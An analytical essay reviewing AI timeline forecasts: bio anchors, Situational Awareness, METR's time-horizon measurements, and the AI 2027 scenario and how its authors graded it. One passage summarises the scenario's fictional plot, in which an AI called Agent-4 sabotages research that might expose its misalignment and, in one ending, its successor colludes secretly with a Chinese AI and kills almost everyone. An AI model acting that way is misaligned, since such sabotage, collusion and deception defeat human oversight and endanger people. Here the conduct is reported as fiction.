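Cotra's larger error was to assume that algorithms would improve about 1.3x a year, when the measured rate is about 3x. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her assumptions with later data, using a report card that John Crox wrote on a successor to her model.

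A simplified version of her calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's range is near 10^35, so effective compute has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Her yearly rates for prices, spending and algorithms are 1.32, 1.41 and 1.32, which multiply to 2.46:

12 / log10(2.46) = 31 years, or 2051

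If only the algorithmic rate changes, from 1.32 to 3, the product is 5.6:

12 / log10(5.6) = 16 years, or 2036

Putting in Epoch's 5x for training compute as well gives 2030.

This version leaves out Cotra's ceilings. For the medium-horizon anchor, she let better algorithms reduce the requirement by a factor of 1,000 at most, and six years of progress at 3x a year nearly reaches that, at a factor of 729. If the ceiling stays, the other nine orders of magnitude must come from cheaper chips and more spending, which takes 33 years at her rates, so the date is 2053 with either algorithmic rate. Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought her forecast very close to current ones, but that is only true if the correction includes the ceiling.

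Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet at recognising images. The amount had halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7x gain in efficiency each year. She used a lower rate because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but not yet at a transformative model. Later work found that efficiency improves far more slowly on easy tasks than on hard ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noted that warning at the time, but only as an aside to his main complaint that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing.

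The current figure could be wrong too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates that come to between 3x and 4x a year. But *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute), finds 16x to 60x for models released from 2023 to 2025. That range is for matching the level of an earlier model, and it includes improvements made after the main training run. If those rates are applied from 2023 onwards, the calculation above gives a date in 2026 or 2027. Either catching up is much easier than advancing the frontier, or twelve orders of magnitude are too few, or a transformative model is due almost immediately.

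Crox's report card is now usually cited as evidence that better inputs would have saved the forecast, because with his changes Tom Davidson's successor model gives a date of about 2030. Epoch's measurements only moved Davidson's date from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox's own estimate that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He admits this estimate is hard to ground in data.

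### The dispute over the anchors

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the twelve orders of magnitude mean nothing, and if he is right, correcting the growth rates doesn't help. In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph only the first. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which a computer could draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy very differently. They know much less about how each uses computation, but Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect a closer match there.

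The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar forecast in 1988. He estimated that a brain performs 10^13 operations a second, and predicted that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and bring human-level AI with them. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, so his hardware forecast was nearly right, but human-level AI did not arrive by 2010.

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that Cotra had estimated when one brute-force route to AI would become affordable, not predicted how people would build it. He argued that by then somebody would have taken that route or found a cheaper one, which made her date a soft upper bound on when AI would arrive. If the anchors were far too high, AI would come sooner. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument in his essay, objecting that the brute-force route might not work at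 all. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would level off in ability not far above GPT-3.

Karnofsky has been closer to right in that disagreement so far. As Alexander notes, the trends linking scale to performance have mostly held and nothing has replaced deep learning, though around 2024 developers also began to let models use more computation on each answer. Karnofsky had claimed only that something "not too far off" the design Yudkowsky meant would be a strong contender. That claim could hold even if Yudkowsky objected that today's systems, with all their additional training, are no longer that design.

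If the date is an upper bound, however, nothing that happens before 2050 could count against it. Cotra thought that some considerations made her date too late and others made it too early, and that it was most reasonable to read it as a "rough central estimate". An early arrival would test that estimate, since a person who put 8% on AI before 2030 would have to change her mind a good deal if it came in 2029.

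Transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, which limits what any retrospective can show. Alexander calls a date in the 2050s implausible because most informed people now expect it between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He also credits Yudkowsky for expecting it before 2050. Both verdicts compare an old forecast with newer forecasts. The measurements have refuted some of Cotra's inputs but not her date.

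The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms have improved 3x a year, matching that run with 2020 methods would take about 10^29 FLOP. This is ten times the median for the lifetime anchor, the lowest of Cotra's anchors, yet Grok 4 did not have an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra gave that anchor only 5% weight, so its failure is weak evidence against her overall forecast. At present rates, the largest run will pass the short-horizon median in about 2028, which will be a better test.

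A later objection concerns Cotra's guess that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based it on comparisons between other human inventions and their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that most of these comparisons would have come out much the same twenty years earlier or later. Yet even at Cotra's slow rate, algorithms improve 256-fold in twenty years. The estimate was therefore hardly specific to 2020, and it is unclear from which year to start counting improvements. Alexander asked his readers whether everybody had missed this.

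It is also unclear whether the date came from the calculation or guided the choice of inputs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led AI 2027, recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of around 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe. If reasonable people can get 2030 or 2050 from the same spreadsheet, its main use is to show which input they disagree about, and in this case researchers could measure that input.

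### Counting orders of magnitude to 2027

Aschenbrenner based his forecast on progress between earlier models rather than on the brain. He likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a bright high-school student, and asked when AI would make another jump of that size. Training compute was growing by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2x, and algorithmic efficiency by about the same. Together they increased effective compute by one order of magnitude a year, so it would grow by nearly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", changes such as step-by-step reasoning and tool use that let a model make better use of abilities it already has. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

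Aschenbrenner's inputs have held up well. Epoch's current rates of 5x a year for training compute and about 3x for algorithms multiply to about 15x, somewhat more than his 10x. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the method unusually well calibrated. Aschenbrenner's forecast was also much easier than Cotra's, because he extended two established trends by three and a half years, while Cotra had to guess at rates over decades.

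A one-year audit in June 2025 found investment, chip production and electricity use roughly where Situational Awareness had forecast. The largest single computing clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 Nvidia H100 chips or equivalent, while the forecast trend implied about 300,000. Revenue was several months behind. The auditor also judged algorithms and unhobbling to be on track, but his ranges (0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year for algorithms and 0.2 to 0.9 for unhobbling) were so wide that almost any plausible year of progress would have fallen within them. One reader added that many new training methods are advertised as offering large savings, but few developers adopt them.

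The figure for unhobbling is also partly circular. The auditor based it in part on improved scores, which effective compute is supposed to predict. One example is a rise from 16% to 71% on a mathematics contest after one company trained its model to reason. If every unexplained improvement counts as more effective compute, effective compute will always seem to predict improvement.

The two-year reviews, in March and June 2026, were more critical. The March review, which Claude mostly wrote and Gemini checked, called revenue the clearest miss. Aschenbrenner had expected $100 billion a year by mid-2026, and the most generous count was $60 billion. That judgment was harsh, since the deadline was still three months away. If revenue doubled every six months, as he predicted, $60 billion in late March would become $100 billion in August. On stricter counts he was further off, since in spring 2026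 OpenAI was earning about $25 billion a year and Anthropic about $20 billion.

The June review rated three of Aschenbrenner's predictions as on track, four as undecided and one, about open models, as wrong. He had expected models that anyone can download to fade as the leading companies kept their best methods secret. Instead, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were three to six months behind the leaders at a fraction of the price, and in December 2026 the gap is still a matter of months. The very best models remain proprietary, but their lead is small, and Aschenbrenner wanted companies to guard their methods like state secrets because he thought this would give the United States a lasting lead. His predictions about hardware look better, since the AI data centre that Huawei has built in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee,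 by Epoch AI's estimate.

Aschenbrenner's most important prediction, that AI will do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, has about a year left. He predicted the inputs accurately, as Moravec did with supercomputers, but that is little evidence that this prediction will come true. Someone who thinks language models will never do original research could have predicted the same data centres and the same fall in training costs, in which case the likelihood ratio between the two views is 1.

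Evidence of how well models do research work is more useful. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work, which is largely research on AI. None of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. This is one organisation's test, and a model released next summer might pass it. The result is still some evidence against the forecast that AI will be able to do a researcher's job by 2027, because someone who expected that would have thought a model had a fair chance of passing in late 2026.

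Forecasters have begun to look for a better link between computation and ability. The AI Futures Project's model still estimates the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder, a coding AI so capable that an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose it. But instead of using comparisons with the brain, the genome or the nematode, the model bases that estimate on time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured in human working time.

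## Task length as a yardstick: METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, introduced time horizons in 2025. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls METR's trend on coding tasks the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding, though a flawed one. Errors in the measure therefore affect some of the most detailed forecasts of superintelligence.

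### How METR measures a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or a failure. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Usually about four people try each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR has no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and uses an expert's figure instead.

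METR then has an AI agent try each task six times, and fits a curve to the results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The probability is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β).

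For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports METR's first time-horizon estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These estimates imply a β of about 0.8, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a little over 40%. On this curve, GPT-5 has a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

The curve averages over tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. METR also excludes work that anyone could split up into shorter tasks, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

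### From two seconds to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) found that the time experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR attributed this to AI agents having more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step. The 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of the original study, puts the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, at the start of the trend, and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at the end. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings in six years.

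METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the same periods, so some of the faster growth came from changing the tasks. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the line between them steeper although the models are the same.

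| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

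The first four rows are METR's estimates from January 2026. METR later corrected an error in its fitting method, lowering recent values by up to 20%. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in mid-January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

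In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results, from a set with much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, this horizon is at the top of Cotra's range, though the tasks differ from the ones she had in mind.

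### Running out of long tasks

*The Autonomous Frontier*, from Zero Shot Press, gives METR's first time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is 11 times the bottom. Adding more long tasks brought the ratio down to about four, but it was above 12 for the next model, Opus 4.6.

The intervals widen because METR can locate the 50% point only with tasks that the AI often fails. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated less than a month after its release. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. As the long tasks run out, the results also depend more on choices in the analysis.

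Longer tasks help, but timing people on them takes many hours of skilled work. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, and four attempts at a 2,000-hour task would take four working years. Even if four people worked in parallel, timing them would take a year, and at its present pace the horizon would grow tenfold in that year. METR will probably have to keep estimating human times for the longest tasks, as it did for most of the new ones in November.

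ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would change if the error grew with task length. This could happen if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this because METR hasn't published the necessary data.

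### Extrapolating to a working year

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Getting from a five-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one takes a 400-fold increase:

log2(2,000 / 5) = 8.6 doublings

The horizon would reach a working year in about 35 months if it doubles every four months, or in about 60 if it doubles every seven. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, that would be October 2028 or late 2030. If the horizon is instead 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months from then, it would reach a working year in July 2028.

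The date depends less on the width of the interval than on the doubling time. It takes 10.1 doublings from the bottom of the first interval for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 from the top, a difference of 14 months if each doubling takes four months. Assuming seven months per doubling instead of four moves the date 25 months later.

The 2,000-hour target is a guess, because the AI Futures Project defines an Automated Coder by what a company would give up rather than by a time horizon. Daniel Kokotajlo first guessed that such a system would have an 80% horizon of three years, then cut that to one year after Opus 4.6 impressed him.

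If time horizons double steadily every four months, that cut brings the date forward by only six months. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved further, from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Eli Lifland's median moved by a similar amount, from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the update lists no change to his required horizon. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% can shift the date by more than the cut did. GPT-5's horizons at those two rates differ by a factor of 5.5, or nearly ten months of progress at the same pace.

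A forecaster can reasonably change the requirement after seeing one model. If an AI with a 12-hour horizon turns out to be far more useful than expected, full automation should require a shorter horizon than the forecaster thought. But being able to change the requirement also makes the forecast hard to test. If an AI reaches a one-year horizon and companies still need their engineers, Kokotajlo could raise the requirement again, with an equally good reason. Because he published his figure, other people would at least see the change. *METR Time Horizons* gives a guess that a horizon of about six months would let AI companies double the speed of their own research. That is a less demanding milestone than an Automated Coder, and nobody has yet been able to check this guess either.

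### Exponential or faster

METR found that an exponential fitted its data on models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown. It also says that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

An AI that could match people on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches. So if such an AI ever arrives, the trend must first become steeper than exponential. This argument is sound, but it doesn't imply when that would happen.

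The two shapes are hard to tell apart with present data. Suppose the horizon was five hours in November 2025 and the next doubling took four months. If every later doubling also takes four months, the horizon is 40 hours after a year. If each one takes 10% less time than the last, it is 52 hours. A single measurement is too imprecise to distinguish 40 from 52, since even the narrower interval for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over twelve. Yet the second curve reaches 2,000 hours after 24 months instead of 35, and goes to infinity at month 40.

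ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A single shift from a slow exponential to a fast one would produce much the same figures, so they don't establish that growth is steadily accelerating. *METR Time Horizons* argues for such a shift. AI companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and they could increase that spending quickly only while it was a small part of their budgets. The author expected the seven-month doubling time to return in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure of 3.6 months shows no sign of that yet. It also shows little further acceleration, since the January figure for models since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from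 different tasks.

A specific curve is easier to reject than a general shape. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's post pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in AI 2027 reached four hours by the end of that year. Falling short of four hours would be evidence against that line but would not rule out slower-growing ones.

Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* also noticed that the 80% horizon had lately grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. In METR's formula, the 50% horizon is 4^(1/β) times the 80% horizon, where β measures how strongly success depends on task length, so this ratio can grow only if β falls. The fall may be real, or it may be noise from having so few long tasks. A METR researcher tried giving every AI the same β, and Nguyen and Fithian confirm that this predicts results left out of the fit better than METR's usual method. A shared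 β fixes the ratio, so the two horizons necessarily grow at the same rate.

Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. He argues that calling AI progress exponential requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. No such scale exists for AI capability. Nguyen and Fithian found a clear example of the problem in METR's data. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take two minutes, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

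Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the measured horizon has grown exponentially, and someone deciding what work to give an AI may care about how many hours a task takes rather than any deeper measure of its difficulty. But extrapolating the trend means assuming that the next doubling will be as easy as the last. Most of the growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was across task lengths where doubling the horizon was easy, and nobody knows whether it becomes hard somewhere between a week and a year.

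### Clean tasks and real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day of anyone's job. The people it timed were new to each task, like a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who knows the project would often be faster. Most jobs also involve working with other people and produce results that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

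METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different levels. If they continue, messy work is only some years behind coding. But the recent acceleration may be limited to fewer fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds it on three measures, which are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because answers are easy to check. A forecaster who applies the four-month pace to all of AI research assumes that the speed-up extends beyond these two fields.

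In November METR added a few tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it.

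In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap. He used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI to estimate the 80% horizon on real work, which came to about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer. Those estimates are not METR's measurements, because Naam derived them by converting Epoch AI's general index of capabilities into horizons. Critics suggested that some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible. Employees can ask for something that nobody could do, whereas METR has seen a person complete most of its tasks.

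Even if Naam's ratios are right, they don't refute the trend. A factor of 33 is five doublings, so if horizons on real work also double every four months, they are 20 months behind. That would delay a forecast of automated research by 20 months without otherwise changing it. Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be more damaging, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to establish a trend, and METR doesn't yet have enough judgment tasks to fit one of its own.

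## The AI 2027 scenario and its grading

The AI Futures Project's regular forecasts grew out of AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It gives dates, and often numbers, for events from mid-2025 onwards, so readers could start checking it within months. The authors have done most of the grading themselves. They cite an essay Kokotajlo wrote four years earlier as evidence that their way of writing forecasts works.

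### What Kokotajlo got right in 2021

Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. He made his best guess about 2022, assumed it was right when guessing about 2023, and continued year by year to 2026. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) credit the essay with predicting models that reason in written steps, sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million.

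*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the essay's first three years, and counts 19 as right, 9 as partly right or ambiguous, and 7 as wrong. The share that came true fell each year, from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024. One of the predictions that most impressed the grader was that AI revenue in 2023 would be high enough to recoup training costs within about a year. Claims about technology did better than claims about society. The grader spent about an hour on the scoring, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, so the exact counts don't mean much.

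Kokotajlo went through his mistakes in an interview with Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). He had expected a flood of AI propaganda, and an internet split into separate systems for liberals and conservatives by 2026. He had also expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024. He thought companies would create AI agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research problems. Other events happened earlier than he predicted. The United States restricted chip exports in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and Astral Codex Ten notes that an AI beat people at Diplomacy in 2022, three years early.

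Collier suggested that the chip factories show a common bias, in which people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical work takes. Kokotajlo disagreed. He had made other predictions that were too cautious: no self-driving cars, no economic growth from AI by 2026, and hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users (he now counts billions).

The essay is good evidence that Kokotajlo can predict a technology's direction a few years ahead. He told Collier that he asked what the obvious next step was, and that he got lucky with the exact years. It is weaker evidence for AI 2027, because the essay stops before AI does much of the work of AI research, and the later parts of AI 2027 depend on that. The decline in accuracy also matters, because the essay's predictions for 2024 were made about three years ahead, slightly longer than the time from AI 2027's publication to the end of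 2027. If Kokotajlo and his co-authors do about as well on 2027 as he did on 2024, roughly half of their separate claims about 2027 will come true. There is also a selection effect, since few people go back to grade the 2021 forecasts that turned out badly.

### From coding agents to superintelligence

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds a series of AIs that are good at AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure how good each AI is with a multiplier, which is how many times faster OpenBrain improves its algorithms than it would without AI. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, with both periods including time spent waiting for experiments.

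| Date in the story | OpenBrain's AI | Algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a "scatterbrained employee" who needs careful management | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50x |

In the scenario, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3 by March 2027. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders at thirty times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because OpenBrain also needs computers for experiments and good judgment about which experiments to run, and extra coding helps with neither. Progress speeds up once the AIs acquire that judgment, and by September OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

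In the scenario, China's government starts to merge the country's AI companies in mid-2026, and its spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027. The Chinese project is therefore only two months behind OpenBrain in September. That month, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is misaligned (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and is sabotaging research that might expose it. Somebody leaks the team's memo to the press, and a committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

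In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 wins the government's trust, makes a secret deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, builds AIs whose reasoning people can read, and in April 2028 reaches superintelligence, which a small committee controls. The writers finished the race ending first and added the slowdown ending to show how things could go better.

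Evidence from 2025 and 2026 bears on the dates in AI 2027 and on the build-up to the takeoff, but it cannot distinguish between the scenario's two endings, because they share every event up to October 2027.

The writers' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates, as they noted on its website in November 2025, and this affects what a fair grader should expect. The scenario reaches a superhuman coder 23 months after publication. Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030, about 63 months after publication. If he expected progress to lag evenly, his median implied about 37% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028, and the scenario reaches it in the second half of 2027, which implies a speed of about 75%.

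### How the authors scored 2025

The AI Futures Project first graded its own scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it estimated a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. If the scenario has a quantity doubling in six months and it really takes nine, the multiplier is 6/9, or 0.67. The project estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

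| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Yearly revenue rate of the leading company | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

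The largest miss in the table is on SWE-bench Verified. The best score was 72% when the scenario came out, and the scenario predicted 85% for the summer. By then, models had gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, about a fifth. The best score at the end of the year was 81%, still below the summer prediction.

The 65% comes from averaging the predictions within each category, such as computing power or revenue, and then averaging the categories. Across all fifteen predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. If those seven averaged exactly 100%, the other eight averaged about 53%.

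Averaging by category seems the better choice. The seven predictions about computing power tend to succeed or fail together, so counting each separately gives a single success too much weight. The AI Futures Project adds that most of its uncertainty is about what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and that capabilities can be measured directly. It also chose the average that makes its own scenario look worse. A pace of 65% was a little slower than Kokotajlo's median implied and much faster than Lifland's.

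The score for time horizons depends heavily on the choice of curve. AI 2027's model produced many possible trajectories, and progress in 2025 went at 1.04 times the pace of a central one among those with a superhuman coder in March 2027. But the graph originally shared mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and progress went at only 0.66 times the pace of that one. A critic could fairly insist on 0.66 because people saw that curve, but 1.04 is the right figure for judging the underlying model.

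Measured by time horizon, public models look set to finish 2026 behind both curves, even though they began the year level with one of them. To keep pace with AI 2027, AI would need an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026 according to the April 2025 model, or about a working year (2,000 hours) according to a handmade trajectory in the newer model. The two figures are about four doublings apart. METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was about one working week, and METR's headline horizons are for 50% success, which is an easier standard. In the scenario, however, OpenBrain keeps its best AIs to itself for months, and real companies may also have stronger models that METR has not measured.

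### The second grading

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) graded the scenario again in August and put progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures and averaging method. Kokotajlo used 75% as his single figure.

This doesn't show that progress sped up from 65%, because the authors changed the list of predictions. They removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025, most of which had come true. They also split one item in two and left out China's computing power for lack of data. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed is reasonable if the aim is to measure the current pace. But a score for how well the scenario has done overall has to include the old misses, which the August figure leaves out.

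The authors' worst result in August was for public attention to AI, which they had predicted would rise. The survey they chose to measure it showed no progress. They wondered whether they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader objected that the people they hear from are those who react to AI news, so the survey deserves more trust than their impression. One of the authors agreed that outsiders should give the chosen measure more weight. He also relayed a better argument for leaving the item out, which is that public attention doesn't change how fast AI improves. That argument would exclude the item from estimates of when AI will arrive, but still count it when grading the scenario.

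The story's events for early 2026, under the heading "Coding Automation", matched reality well, but those for mid-2026 did not. As far as the graders could tell, China had not merged its AI projects or made an all-out effort to get computing power. Chinese models were four to seven months behind the leaders on Epoch AI's index, close to the six months in the story, but without any of the government action that explains how China keeps up in the story. In the story, OpenBrain had also improved its security by mid-2026, but the graders judged that OpenAI and Anthropic had not reached the same level.

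### Stretching the calendar

The authors use the pace multiplier to adjust the scenario's dates. In AI 2027 the takeoff lasts through 2027, so it starts about 21 months after April 2025 and ends about 33 months after. At 65% of that speed, the times become:

21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or December 2027

33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

The takeoff lengthens from 12 months to more than 18. Applying the same method to the August range moves the Automated Coder from the beginning of 2027 to between March 2027 (at 90%) and October 2027 (at 70%).

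This calculation assumes that one number describes the lag, that the lag will stay the same for years, and that a lag measured on revenue and benchmarks also applies to AI improving itself. It also assumes that the later events will happen at all. The authors don't accept every part of it. In February they expected companies to find it harder to keep expanding their computing power and staff, and allowing for this, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

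The least safe assumption is that a single number can describe the pace of the whole scenario, because the item that matters most for a takeoff scored lowest. In the February grading, uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' own software research) advanced at 17% of the predicted pace. If the whole scenario moved that slowly, the takeoff would start 124 months after April 2025, in 2035.

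A review on the blog Second Thoughts highlighted this figure, and one of the scenario's authors replied that it came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. A METR trial had since found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025, so the authors now thought they had overestimated uplift then. In a comment on the grading, an author at the AI Futures Project said this revision arguably made the score unfairly harsh, because uplift had grown considerably during 2025.

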